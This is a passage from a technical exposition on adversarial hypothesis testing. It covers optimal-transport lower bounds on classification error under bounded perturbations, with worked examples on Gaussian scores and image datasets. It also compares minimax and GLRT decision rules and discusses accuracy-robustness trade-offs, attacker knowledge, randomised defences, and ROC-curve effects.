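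v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ P(A^ε ∪ B^ε) + P(A^ε ∩ B^ε) = v(A) + v(B).

In earlier work, the attacked error of some classifiers was technically undefined, because enlarging a Borel set can produce a set that is not Borel. Borel sets are the usual sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog also proved that in Euclidean space the enlarged set always belongs to the somewhat larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets, so its probability is well defined.

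### Pairs that no classifier can get right

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the lowest attainable error by considering pairs of inputs from opposite classes. Suppose x belongs to class -1, x′ belongs to class +1, and some point z lies within ε of both. The adversary can replace either input with z. A classifier gives z one label, so it is wrong about x or about x′. When a norm measures the size of the change, such a point z exists exactly when x and x′ are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can then move both to the midpoint.

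Now pair off the whole of one class with the whole of the other. Every pair at most 2ε apart costs the classifier at least one error, and the adversary looks for the pairing with the most such pairs. Let D_ε be the smallest share of mass that any coupling of P₀ and P₁ leaves in pairs more than 2ε apart. This is an optimal-transport cost, in which a move costs 1 if it is longer than 2ε and nothing otherwise. A share 1 - D_ε of the pairs then contains at least one error each, so the attacked Type I and Type II errors of any classifier add up to at least 1 - D_ε. With equal priors,

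lowest attacked error = (1 - D_ε) / 2.

The pairing argument shows only that the error cannot be lower than this bound. Equality holds because some classifier attains it, as a small example helps to show. Suppose class -1 consists of the scores -2, -0.6 and 0.3, class +1 consists of the scores 0.1, 1.0 and 2.5, and ε is 0.5. Two scores conflict if they belong to different classes and are at most 1.0 apart. There are three conflicts: -0.6 with 0.1, 0.3 with 0.1, and 0.3 with 1.0. Two of these, but not all three, can be chosen without using a score twice, so every classifier makes at least two errors on the six scores.

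König's theorem on graphs with two kinds of nodes implies that the largest number of conflicts that share no points equals the smallest number of points whose removal ends all conflicts. Here, removing 0.1 and 0.3 is enough. A cutoff at 0.2 then classifies the other four scores correctly wherever the adversary moves them. The lowest error under attack is therefore two in six, or 33%, although a classifier could label all six scores correctly if nobody moved them.

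For general distributions, Pydi and Jog's 2019 proof replaces König's theorem with one by Strassen:

D_ε = the largest value of P₁(A) - P₀(A^2ε) over all closed sets A.

This formula gives a good classifier, which assigns class +1 to every point within ε of A. An attack cannot push an input of class +1 out of this region if it starts in A, or push an input of class -1 into the region if it starts more than 2ε from A. The two error rates under attack therefore add up to at most 1 - P₁(A) + P₀(A^2ε), and for the best A this bound equals 1 - D_ε.

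Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the bound is exact if the classifier may be any measurable function, which in practice means any rule. A neural network can represent only some of these rules, so the bound is still a lower bound on its error but may not be exact.

At ε = 0, only identical inputs conflict. The best coupling then leaves the overlap of the two distributions in place, so D₀ equals the total variation (TV) distance and the formula becomes (1 - TV)/2, the same as for a test without an adversary. For positive ε, Pydi and Jog showed in 2022 that D_ε is the smallest TV distance between any distribution in the W∞ ball around P₀ and any in the ball around P₁. The adversary moves the two classes as close together as the budget allows, and the classifier's task is then an ordinary test between the two resulting distributions.

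D_ε is not a distance, because it can be zero for distributions that differ. If three distributions put all their mass at 0, 2ε and 4ε respectively, the adversary can make the first indistinguishable from the second, and the second from the third, but not the first from the third.

The same paper also found that, in Euclidean space, the lowest worst-case error is the same whether the classifier or the adversary is chosen first. An adversary who fixes the two attacked distributions without knowing the classifier can therefore force as high an error as one who knows it, provided the classifier is the best possible one. Against a poorer classifier, knowing it in advance may still let the adversary force a higher error.

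The formula counts an error whenever the decision differs from the original label, however much the input has changed. Pydi and Jog contrast this with a definition that uses the correct label of the perturbed input. Under that definition, a classifier that always gives the correct label has no error under attack at any budget. The two definitions agree when the budget is too small to change an input's correct label, and the bound is a reasonable standard only for such budgets.

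### The Gaussian case

In the running example, the adversary raises every score of class -1 by 0.5 and lowers every score of class +1 by 0.5. The means move from -1.5 and +1.5 to -1.0 and +1.0, so the distance between the classes falls from three standard deviations to two. The TV distance falls from 0.866 to 0.683, and the lowest error rises from 6.7% to

Φ(-1.0) = 15.9%.

The adversary cannot do better than this shift. With the cutoff at 0, the adversary can push a class -1 score across only if it starts above -0.5, one standard deviation above its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. The same holds for class +1 by symmetry. The shift forces an error of at least 15.9% on every classifier, and no attack can raise the cutoff's error above 15.9%, so both are optimal. The adversary can match 31.7% of each class with scores of the other class no more than 1.0 away, and half of the matched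 scores are misclassified.

For two normal distributions with means μ₀ < μ₁ and a common standard deviation σ, Pydi and Jog give the lowest error as

Φ(-((μ₁ - μ₀)/2 - ε)/σ)

as long as ε is less than half the gap between the means. For larger budgets it is 50%.

| Budget ε | Lowest error in the running example | Error of the cutoff at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
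| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 69.1% |

When ε is above 1.5, the adversary can push a typical score across the cutoff, and a classifier that always gives the same answer does better than one that uses the cutoff.

When the two classes are not equally common, the adversary needs a partial matching, which Pydi and Jog worked out in 2022. If inputs of class -1 are T times as common as those of class +1, each unit of probability mass in class -1 can be matched with up to T units in class +1. The lowest error is then the prior probability of class +1 multiplied by the largest share of that class that the adversary can match. If class +1 makes up 1% of inputs in the running example, the adversary can match 95% of it, and the lowest error is 0.95%, compared with 0.63% without an attack. A classifier that never decides for class +1 has an error of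 1%, so under attack, using the score can reduce the average error by only 0.05 percentage points.

There is also a formula for the lowest error when the classes have different spreads. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The lowest error is 25.8% without an adversary, and an adversary with a budget of 0.5 raises it to 36.0%. The best attack moves scores of the narrow class away from zero and scores of the wide class towards it, so scores in the same class move in opposite directions on either side of zero.

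With many features, the damage depends on how the norm of the budget fits the data. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with means μ and -μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, for any budget described by a convex set that is symmetric about the origin. The best attack again shifts each class by a constant vector z towards the other, and the lowest error is Φ(-a), where

a = the smallest value of √((μ - z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ - z)) over all shifts z within the budget.

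Changes to an image are usually measured by ℓ₂ (the Euclidean length of the change) or ℓ∞ (the largest change to any single feature). If the features are independent with variance 1, an ℓ∞ adversary reduces the mean of every feature by ε and makes any feature whose mean is smaller than ε useless for classification.

Suppose one classifier uses a single feature with mean 1.5 in class +1 and -1.5 in class -1, and another uses 225 features, each with means 0.1 and -0.1. Without an adversary, the lowest error is 6.7% for both, because √(225 × 0.1²) is also 1.5. An ℓ₂ budget of 0.1 raises this error to 8.1% for both. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raises it to 8.1% for the single strong feature but to 50% for the 225 weak ones. Data whose classes differ slightly in very many features can therefore be easy to classify without an adversary but impossible to classify robustly against small ℓ∞ changes.

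Other researchers derived limits from the way probability concentrates in high dimensions. For unit-variance Gaussian noise in any number of dimensions, expanding a region with a probability of 6.7% by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5 raises its probability to at least 15.9%. A classifier that misclassifies 6.7% of such a class will therefore misclassify at least 15.9% of it when an attacker can shift inputs by up to that distance. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that limits of this kind depend on the classifier's ordinary error and become trivial if that error is zero. The transport bound can be positive even when the ordinary error is zero, as with the six scores above.

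### Bounds for image datasets

To apply the bound to real data, Bhagoji and colleagues treated a set of images as the whole distribution, with equal probability on each image. This makes the calculation a matching problem like the one with six scores. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, labelled 3 and 7, in each of three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They calculated the distance between every two images from different classes, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and used a standard algorithm to find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice.

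They compared the results with those of neural networks they had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The networks' ordinary accuracy was 99.9% on the first two collections and 97% on CIFAR-10. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget up to which the bound is zero or nearly zero | Largest ℓ∞ budget at which training had worked | ℓ₂ budget beyond which training failed to converge |
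|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | just below 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | just below 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The minimum error jumps at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 because the adversary can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, which gives every classifier an error of 50%. At smaller budgets, the ℓ∞ bound is of little use for judging a network, because images of different classes are too far apart for the adversary to make them identical.

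The ℓ₂ bounds are more informative. On all three datasets, the trained networks had a higher error than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers measured the networks' errors with one attack, and a stronger attack might have found more errors.

Bhagoji and colleagues evaluated the networks on the same data they used to calculate the bound, so a difference between training and test images does not explain this gap. There is a classifier that would get more of these images right under attack than the networks did, but it might only store the images and label the surroundings of each one, which would not help with new images. The comparison also uses networks and training methods from 2019, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about later defences.

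Pydi and Jog made the same calculation for classes 3 and 5, with 5,000 images per class, and added SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Most images from different classes were again far apart, and the bounds stayed at zero up to large budgets. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ bound was still zero at a budget of 40/255 (about 0.16).

### What does a bound on a dataset say about the population?

A bound of zero for 10,000 images does not mean that a perfectly robust classifier exists for all images of the same kind. The running example with ε = 0 is the most extreme case. Two scores then conflict only if they are identical, which practically never happens with random draws from a normal distribution. The bound is therefore zero for a sample of any size, but the lowest error for the population is 6.7%.

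The bound for a random sample is generally too low on average. The classifier with the lowest attacked error in the population has the same error, on average, on random samples. The best classifier for a particular sample does at least as well on that sample, so the average of the sample bounds cannot exceed the population's lowest error. A clearly positive bound on a large random sample is therefore evidence that robust classification is limited in the population as well, while a bound of zero is nearly uninformative. The problem is worst for images, because two sampled photographs from different classes are usually far apart in thousands of dimensions, even if the population contains much closer pairs.

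Allowing for sampling error with a slightly larger budget does not close the gap for W∞ distances. Pydi and Jog recount an observation by Bertsimas and colleagues that if the population distribution is unbounded, like a Gaussian, no W∞ ball around a finite sample contains it, whatever the radius.

Pydi and Jog instead replace each image in the sample with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. The two classes then overlap, and the bound becomes positive. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ budget of 3, it rises from zero to 25% if the standard deviation of each Gaussian is half the average distance between images of the two classes.

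The 25% bound applies to images with heavy added noise, not to ordinary photographs. Two Gaussians whose centres are 2σ apart have a lowest error of 15.9% even without an adversary, so much of the 25% probably comes from the noise. Since the bound without noise is zero at a budget of 3, images from different classes are more than 6 apart, so σ must be more than 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel is then more than three times the whole range from black to white. Pydi and Jog motivate the calculation by the common practice of adding noise to training images, but that practice does not change the images the classifier is later used on.

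### More than two classes

Pairs are not enough when there are three or more classes, because the adversary may be able to move inputs from several classes to the same point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the bound to this case. They list every set of examples from different classes whose neighbourhoods share a common point, and call these sets the hyperedges of a conflict hypergraph. Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels v correctly under the worst attack. If the adversary can move all the examples in a set to one point, the classifier's probabilities for their labels at that point add up to at most 1. The highest attainable accuracy is therefore the solution of a linear program:

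maximise Σ p_v q_v, with every q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over each hyperedge.

Three equally likely examples from three different classes, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, show why the larger sets matter. If the sides are at most 1.73ε long, all three neighbourhoods share a point. The adversary can move every example there, so the lowest error is two thirds. If the sides are between 1.73ε and 2ε, every pair of neighbourhoods overlaps, but no point lies in all three. The classifier can then pick either of the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two neighbourhoods overlap, so the lowest error is one half.

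The coin toss is essential in the second case. Any two of the three examples conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one of them, and its error is two thirds. With two classes and equal priors, randomness gives no advantage because a deterministic rule already reaches the bound.

The full linear program is often too large to solve. With ten classes and 1,000 images in each, there are about 10³⁰ sets that might be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore also studied a program that includes only sets of up to m examples. Leaving out constraints can only lower the computed error, so the result is still a lower bound on the true minimum. It equals the lowest error in an easier game, where the classifier receives a list of m classes that includes the correct one. For the smaller triangle, using only pairs lowers the bound from two thirds to one half.

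On benchmark datasets, these reduced programs came close to the true optimum, and a separate upper bound nearly matched them for commonly used budgets. A quicker method, which combines the bounds for each pair of classes, gave a very loose result. Dai and colleagues also found that the gap between adversarially trained networks and the best possible classifier was much larger with many classes than with two.

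## Which decision rule should a defender use, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the best rule if the defender knew the attack in advance. In practice the defender knows at most the attacker's budget, so each class is a composite hypothesis, with one distribution for every attack the budget allows.

Usually no single rule is best against all of these attacks. In the running example, an attacker could raise every score by 0.5. The means would then be -1.0 and +2.0, and a cutoff at 0.5 would have an error of 6.7%, compared with 9.1% for the cutoff at 0. But against an attacker who moves the classes towards each other, the cutoff at 0.5 has an error of 18.8%, compared with 15.9% for the cutoff at 0. The defender can therefore choose a rule by preparing for the worst attack, or by estimating the attack from the observation.

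### Preparing for the worst attack

Bhagoji and colleagues derived the minimax rule, along with the optimal-transport bound, for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and -μ. If the features are independent with equal variance and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the rule decides for class +1 when

Σ g(μᵢ)xᵢ > 0, where g(u) = sign(u) × max(0, |u| - ε).

The function g shrinks every mean by ε and sets those smaller than ε to zero. The best rule for clean data has the same form but uses the weights μᵢ instead of g(μᵢ).

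The difference matters when there are two features of unequal strength. Let the means be ±(1.5, 0.4), the noise variance 1 and the budget 0.5. The first feature is the score from the running example. The second feature's mean is smaller than the budget, so an attacker can reverse its sign. In class +1 its average falls from 0.4 to -0.1, which makes it evidence for the wrong class. The minimax weights are (1.0, 0), so the rule ignores the second feature.

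| Weight of the second feature relative to the first | Error on clean data | Error under the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (best for clean data) | 6.0% | 17.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 16.2% |
| 0 (minimax) | 6.7% | 15.9% |

Ignoring the weak feature lowers accuracy on clean data by 0.7 percentage points and raises it by about twice as much under the full attack. But if the attacker moves each feature by less than about 0.23, the rule for clean data is still more accurate.

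The gap between the rules can be much larger when there are many weak features. The rule for clean data is wrong more than half the time once ε exceeds Σμᵢ²/Σ|μᵢ|, however little noise there is. The minimax rule is right more than half the time until ε reaches the largest |μᵢ|. In the two-feature example, these limits are 1.27 and 1.5.

### Estimating the attack

The generalised likelihood-ratio test (GLRT) is a standard method for composite hypotheses. For each class, the defender finds the perturbation that would make the observation most likely, then chooses the class with the higher likelihood. *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2020) proposed this test as a defence against adversarial inputs.

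For Gaussian noise and an ℓ∞ budget, the calculation is short. Under class k, with mean m_k, the perturbation that best explains an observation x is the difference x - m_k, with each feature clipped to the range from -ε to ε. What remains unexplained is g(x - m_k), where g is the same function as in the minimax rule. The test chooses the class with the smaller cost

C_k = Σ g(xᵢ - m_k,ᵢ)².

When ε = 0, this means choosing the nearer mean. In the running example, which has only one feature, the GLRT is the cutoff at 0, so it is the same as the minimax rule.

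With two features, the rules differ. The minimax rule applies g to the means, so it ignores a weak feature whatever its observed value. The GLRT applies g to the gap between the observation and each mean, so it discounts a feature only as far as a permitted perturbation could explain that gap. For the observation (-0.1, 0.6), the GLRT costs are 1.21 for class +1 and 1.06 for class -1, so the GLRT chooses class -1, as does the minimax rule. For (-0.1, 1.4), no permitted perturbation can fully explain the second feature under either class, and that feature is further from the mean of class -1. The costs are now 1.46 and 2.50, so the GLRT chooses class +1, while the minimax rule still chooses class -1.

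This flexibility does not always protect the defender. In the two-feature example, the GLRT has an error of 6.1% on clean data but just over 17% under the full attack, almost the same as the rule that ignores attacks.

Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021) give a longer comparison in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*. They proved that, with two classes, the worst attack on the GLRT is again to shift every feature by ε towards the other class. They then compared the rules in simulations with a design budget of 1 and attacks of varying strength. The table gives error rates calculated from the formulas for two of their examples; the GLRT rates are approximate.

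| Example | Shift per feature | Best rule for clean data | Minimax rule | GLRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features with mean 1.1 and 18 with mean 0.9; noise variance 1 | 0 | 0.002% | 6.0% | under 0.1% |
| | 0.5 | 2.9% | 19.8% | 4% |
| | 1 | 63% | 44% | 62% |
| 1 feature with mean 2 and 9 with mean 0.5; noise variance 0.25 | 0 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | under 0.01% |
| | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
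| | 1 | 58% | 2.3% | 9% |

In the first example, the minimax rule discards 18 of the 20 features because a full attack could just reverse them. If the attacker uses only half the budget, however, the GLRT has about a fifth of the minimax rule's error. The GLRT has this advantage when some features have means smaller than the budget but larger than the shift the attacker actually makes. In the second example, the discarded features have a mean of only 0.5, so the advantage disappears once the attacker shifts each feature by 0.5.

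Puranik and colleagues describe the GLRT as competitive with the minimax rule under the full attack, but their proof concerns low noise. In that case, a feature whose mean exceeds ε contributes to the difference between the two costs nearly as it does to the minimax rule. A weaker feature adds a small error in favour of the wrong class, but this error is of the order of the noise variance and becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. In the first example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the strongest features exceed the budget by only 0.1, so the small errors from 18 features outweigh the useful evidence.

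The minimax rule is therefore safer if attackers are likely to use the whole budget. If few attacks will reach that limit, the GLRT may have a much lower error in ordinary use.

The GLRT is also easier to extend, because applying it doesn't require solving a game and the formula for C_k stays the same with three or more classes. Puranik and colleagues knew of no minimax rule for three or more classes, so they ran the two-class minimax rule on every pair of classes and accepted an answer only if one class won all its comparisons. In an example with three classes and 20 features, the GLRT again did better than this substitute against weak attacks. These results all assume that the defender knows the class means and the noise, which is rarely true of images.

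### Must a robust rule be less accurate?

In the two-feature example, no rule is best both with and without an attack. In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) argued that such a trade-off is inevitable and that a classifier can reach its maximum accuracy only by becoming more sensitive to manipulation.

Their theorem concerns a single score x. A rule consists of boundary points y that divide the line into regions for the two classes, and its accuracy A(y, θ) depends on parameters θ of the class distributions, such as their means and standard deviations. An attacker who manipulates the data changes these parameters. The sensitivity of the rule is the fastest rate at which its accuracy changes with any one of them:

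S(y) = the largest |∂A/∂θⱼ| over all parameters j.

Let y* be the most accurate boundaries. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- At y*, one parameter θⱼ has a strictly larger |∂A/∂θⱼ| than every other parameter.
- For at least one boundary, the most accurate position changes with θⱼ, and the second derivative of accuracy with respect to that boundary is not zero.

The derivative of S with respect to y is not zero at y*, so some small move of the boundaries lowers the sensitivity. No move can raise the accuracy, because it is highest at y*.

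The proof starts from the fact that ∂A/∂y is zero at the most accurate boundaries, whatever the value of θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θⱼ, while y* moves along with θⱼ, gives

∂²A/∂y∂θⱼ = -(∂²A/∂y²)(∂y*/∂θⱼ).

The first assumption implies that the left side is the derivative of the sensitivity, up to its sign. The second implies that the right side is not zero. Moving the boundaries by a small distance δ therefore lowers the sensitivity in proportion to δ. It lowers the accuracy only in proportion to δ², because A is flat at its maximum.

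Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian classes with means 0 and 9 and standard deviations 9 and 4. The most accurate rule chooses the second class for scores between 3.7 and 18.8 and is right 78.9% of the time. Widening this interval to 1.8–20.6 reduces the accuracy to 77.7% and the sensitivity from 0.033 to 0.020. If an attacker then changes the means to 1 and 7 and the standard deviations to 11 and 5.5, the accuracy falls to 68.0% with the original interval and 69.4% with the wider one.

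The theorem does not apply to the running example when the parameters are the two class means, as in Al Makdah and colleagues' discussion of Gaussian classes with equal variance. At the cutoff 0, both derivatives have the same size, 0.065, so neither is strictly the largest and the first assumption fails. The conclusion fails too, because 0 is both the most accurate cutoff and the least sensitive one in its neighbourhood. Moving the cutoff to the right puts it where the density of class +1 is higher, which increases the sensitivity to that class's mean, and moving it to the left does the same for class -1. At 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.086. The sensitivity is lower than at 0 only for cutoffs beyond ±3, where the accuracy is at most 53%.

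The two means tie for any pair of distributions that can shift without changing shape. Raising both means by the same small amount has the same effect on accuracy as lowering all boundaries by that amount, which has no first-order effect at y*, so the two derivatives must add up to zero. The first assumption therefore fails whenever the most damaging parameter is a class mean. The theorem applies in the example with standard deviations of 9 and 4 because the most damaging parameter there is one of the standard deviations. Al Makdah and colleagues also give an example in which the means tie for the largest derivative, and the trade-off at maximum accuracy disappears.

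They point out that the trade-off returns in that example if sensitivity is measured by the Euclidean length of the vector of derivatives, which does not require a single largest derivative. The trade-off does not return in the running example, because the derivative of this measure is zero at the cutoff 0 by symmetry and the measure increases on both sides.

Sensitivity describes very small changes to the distributions. Defending against a perturbation budget also doesn't reduce accuracy in the running example, because a cutoff at 0 is the best rule both without an attack and for every budget up to 1.5. This result depends on the equal priors. If class +1 made up 10% of inputs, the best cutoff would be 0.73 without an attack and 1.10 against a budget of 0.5.

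For equally common Gaussian classes with independent features of equal variance, the best rule for clean data has weights μ and the minimax rule has weights g(μ). The two rules are the same, up to scale, when all informative features are equally strong. Otherwise, the minimax rule gives relatively less weight to the weaker features and loses some accuracy on clean data. This trade-off also depends on the shape of the budget. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget does most damage by moving each class straight towards the other, which shortens μ without changing its direction, so the best rule for clean data is also minimax. In the two-feature example, this rule has an error of 6.0% on clean data and 14.6% against an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5.

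The discussion above is about choosing a rule for given data. Better data can improve accuracy and robustness together. Al Makdah and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian classes with equal variance, the most accurate rule becomes more accurate and less sensitive as the classes move apart.

### How much does the attacker know?

The worst attacks so far require the attacker to know the true class of each input, because the direction of the shift depends on it. A spammer knows that their email is spam, but someone tampering with all the traffic on a network may not know the class of each message. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hypothesis Testing*, Jin and Lai compared attackers who know the true class with attackers who don't, for observations that take finitely many ordered values. The attacker sees the observation and may change it by a limited number of steps, possibly at random.

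In one of their examples, each observation takes one of six values, and the attacker can move it by one step. The table gives probabilities in units of 1/32.

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0, no attack | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| H1, no attack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| H0 and H1, attacker knows the hypothesis | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| H0, attacker does not know it | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
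| H1, attacker does not know it | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Without an attack, the lowest average error is 34.4%. An attacker who knows the true hypothesis can make the two distributions identical, which raises the error to 50%. An attacker who does not know it must change each observed value in the same way under both hypotheses. The best such attack moves 2 and 4 to 3, and moves 3 and 5 to 4. Observing 3 or 4 then doesn't help the defender identify the hypothesis, but observing 1 or 6 still does, and the lowest error is 43.8%.

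In the running example, the error rate is 6.7% without an attack, 11.5% if the attacker does not know the class and 15.9% if the attacker does. With the cutoff at 0, an attacker who does not know the class can reverse every decision on a score between -0.5 and 0.5. This turns many correct decisions into errors, but it also corrects some of the classifier's mistakes. A defender who assumes the attacker knows the class therefore overestimates the danger from one who does not.

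With two Gaussian classes, an attacker gains nothing from seeing the random noise in each observation. Puranik and colleagues showed that, either way, the same fixed shift is the worst attack on the clean rule, the minimax rule and the GLRT. With more classes, seeing the noise can help, because the attacker can check which wrong classes the attack can reach for each observation.

For an attacker who knows the hypothesis, Jin and Lai derived the lowest error exactly, provided that H0 is at least as likely as H1 for all values up to some point and less likely beyond it. With a budget of ε steps, the smallest possible sum of the two errors is the smaller of 1 and

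the minimum over cutoffs j of P₀(X > j - ε) + P₁(X ≤ j + ε).

The two terms are the error rates, under attack, of a cutoff between j and j + 1. The best defence is therefore a single cutoff if there is one whose two error rates sum to less than 1. Otherwise, it is an answer that ignores the data.

Accuracy on clean data does not determine how well even the best rule can withstand an attack. *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, an earlier conference paper by Jin and Lai, takes two distributions on ten values and then swaps the probabilities of the first and fourth values under H0. The swap moves probability from near the boundary to the far end of the range. The lowest error without an attack, calculated from these distributions, is 26.2% in both versions. With an attack budget of one step, it rises to 40.3% in the original and 36.9% after the swap.

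### Who moves first, and should the defender randomise?

Pydi and Jog showed that the order of moves does not change the lowest worst-case error. Jin and Lai proved a similar result for observations with finitely many values by letting both sides randomise. The error is then linear in the attacker's probabilities and, separately, in the defender's, so their result follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. The best defence is a Bayes test between the two distributions that result from the optimal attack.

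When these distributions agree on some values, the Bayes test allows any decision there, but not every decision is safe. In the six-value example, the attacked distributions agree everywhere. A defender who breaks every tie using the old cutoff between 3 and 4 lets the attacker cause an error of 53%, which is worse than ignoring the data.

The transport bound showed that randomising does not help the defender against a perturbation budget when the two classes are equally common. The same is true for any priors if the attacker knows the class and can choose a change for each input. Let φ(x) again be the probability of deciding for class +1 at x. Each threshold u between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic rule that decides for class +1 exactly where φ(x) > u. On an input of class -1, the attacker can raise the probability of an error to the highest value of φ within reach, which equals the share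 of thresholds for which the attacker can push the input into the region for class +1. On an input of class +1, the attacker can lower φ to its lowest value within reach, and the probability of an error is then the share of thresholds for which the attacker can push the input out of that region. The worst-case error of the randomised rule is therefore the average of the worst-case errors of these deterministic rules, so at least one of them does at least as well as the randomised rule.

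The argument breaks down if the attacker has to choose one distribution for all inputs and cannot adapt to each of them. Suppose an observation has three possible values. Ordinary inputs follow the distribution (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and an attacker can generate inputs from either (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) or (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Ordinary and attacked inputs are equally common. The outcome depends on who has to commit and whether randomising is allowed:

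| Order of moves | Lowest error for the defender |
|---|---|
| The defender first commits to a deterministic rule | 40% |
| The attacker first commits to one of the two distributions | 30% |
| Both may randomise, in either order | 35% |

The best randomised rule always flags the first value, flags the second with probability 1/2 and never flags the third. The second value is strong evidence for one of the attacker's two distributions but evidence against the other. Always flagging it would cause too many false alarms, but if the defender never flagged it, the attacker would switch to the distribution that produces it most often. The attacker's best strategy is to use the first distribution with probability 2/3.

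Randomising can also help when there are more than two classes, as in the equilateral triangle example, or when a strict limit on the Type I error falls between the values that deterministic rules can attain.

### Attackers with costs of their own

Minimax rules assume that the attacker cares only about causing errors. Real attackers also want to keep their costs down or preserve the purpose of the attack, such as selling something through a spam email. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) includes these aims in the attacker's payoff. A normal user generates n independent observations from a known distribution p, while an attacker chooses a distribution q from a set Q and generates n independent observations from q. The attacker's payoff is the probability of escaping detection minus a penalty c(q). The defender minimises a weighted sum of the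 probabilities of a miss and a false alarm.

Under mild conditions, this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The attacker may have to randomise over Q. The defender can use a likelihood-ratio test, with p under H0 and the attacker's mixture of distributions under H1, and needs to randomise only at ties. There may be no equilibrium without randomising, but one does exist when the defender has a fixed limit on false alarms and each observation is 0 or 1. The defender can then flag a sample when it contains too many ones.

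With a large sample, the defender can detect almost any attack, so the attacker gains little from disguising it and chooses distributions close to q\*, the one with the lowest cost. Yasodharan and Loiseau proved that the defender's error then falls at the same exponential rate as in a test between the two simple hypotheses p and q\*. In their coin-toss example, normal users produce heads with probability 0.5 and the lowest-cost attack does so with probability 0.8. The error after n tosses is then roughly proportional to e^(-0.054n).

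This result requires that a test designed for q\* would also catch every other attack in Q. Formally, every distribution in Q must be closer to q\* than to p in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yasodharan and Loiseau tested a case that violates this condition. The attacker could choose any probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, and its payoff fell by 3 for each unit of distance from 0.9. A test that separates the normal user's probability of 0.5 from 0.9 places its cutoff at about 73% heads, so an attacker who uses 0.7 usually passes as a normal user. Choosing 0.7 instead of 0.9 lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.6, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of escape by more than that. In the numerical equilibrium, the error fell at a rate of about 0.032 per observation, whereas the test against q\* alone would have given 0.111, so the defender would need about three and a half times as many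 observations to reduce the error by the same factor.

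## What does an attack do to the ROC curve?

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance under attack by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them. It does not show which of the two error rates grew. In the running example, cutoffs at +0.83 and -0.83 both have a robust accuracy of 76.8% when the adversary uses the full budget of 0.5 on both classes. However, the first wrongly flags 3.4% of class -1 and misses 43% of class +1, while the second has these error rates swapped. In a spam filter where class +1 is spam, the first cutoff would let through nearly half of the spam, and the second would block nearly half of the legitimate mail.

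When positives are rare, robust accuracy may barely change. Suppose 1% of inputs belong to class +1, the cutoff is 0.83, and the attacker alters only that class. Accuracy falls from 98.8% to 98.6%, but the share of positives the classifier detects falls from 75% to 57%.

A robustness evaluation needs to report both error rates, not only the one the attacker wants to raise. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out that a classifier that always answers "positive" has no misses under any attack but flags every negative. They distinguish attacks that lower the true-positive rate from attacks that raise the false-positive rate. The second group includes a less familiar kind of attack that changes an input's true class without changing the classifier's output.

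### One-sided and two-sided attacks

On clean data, the cutoff at 0.83 has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 75%. How an attack changes these rates depends on which class the attacker can alter and whether the defender then moves the cutoff.

In spam and malware detection, usually only the positives come from an adversary. Here the adversary lowers every score of class +1 by 0.5, which reduces the true-positive rate to 57%. The false-positive rate stays at 1% because the negatives are unchanged, so the ROC curve moves straight down.

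In biometrics, the positives are genuine users and the attackers are impostors, so an attack moves the curve to the right instead. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) simulated this in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* for a system that combined face and fingerprint scores in a likelihood ratio. At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, it accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

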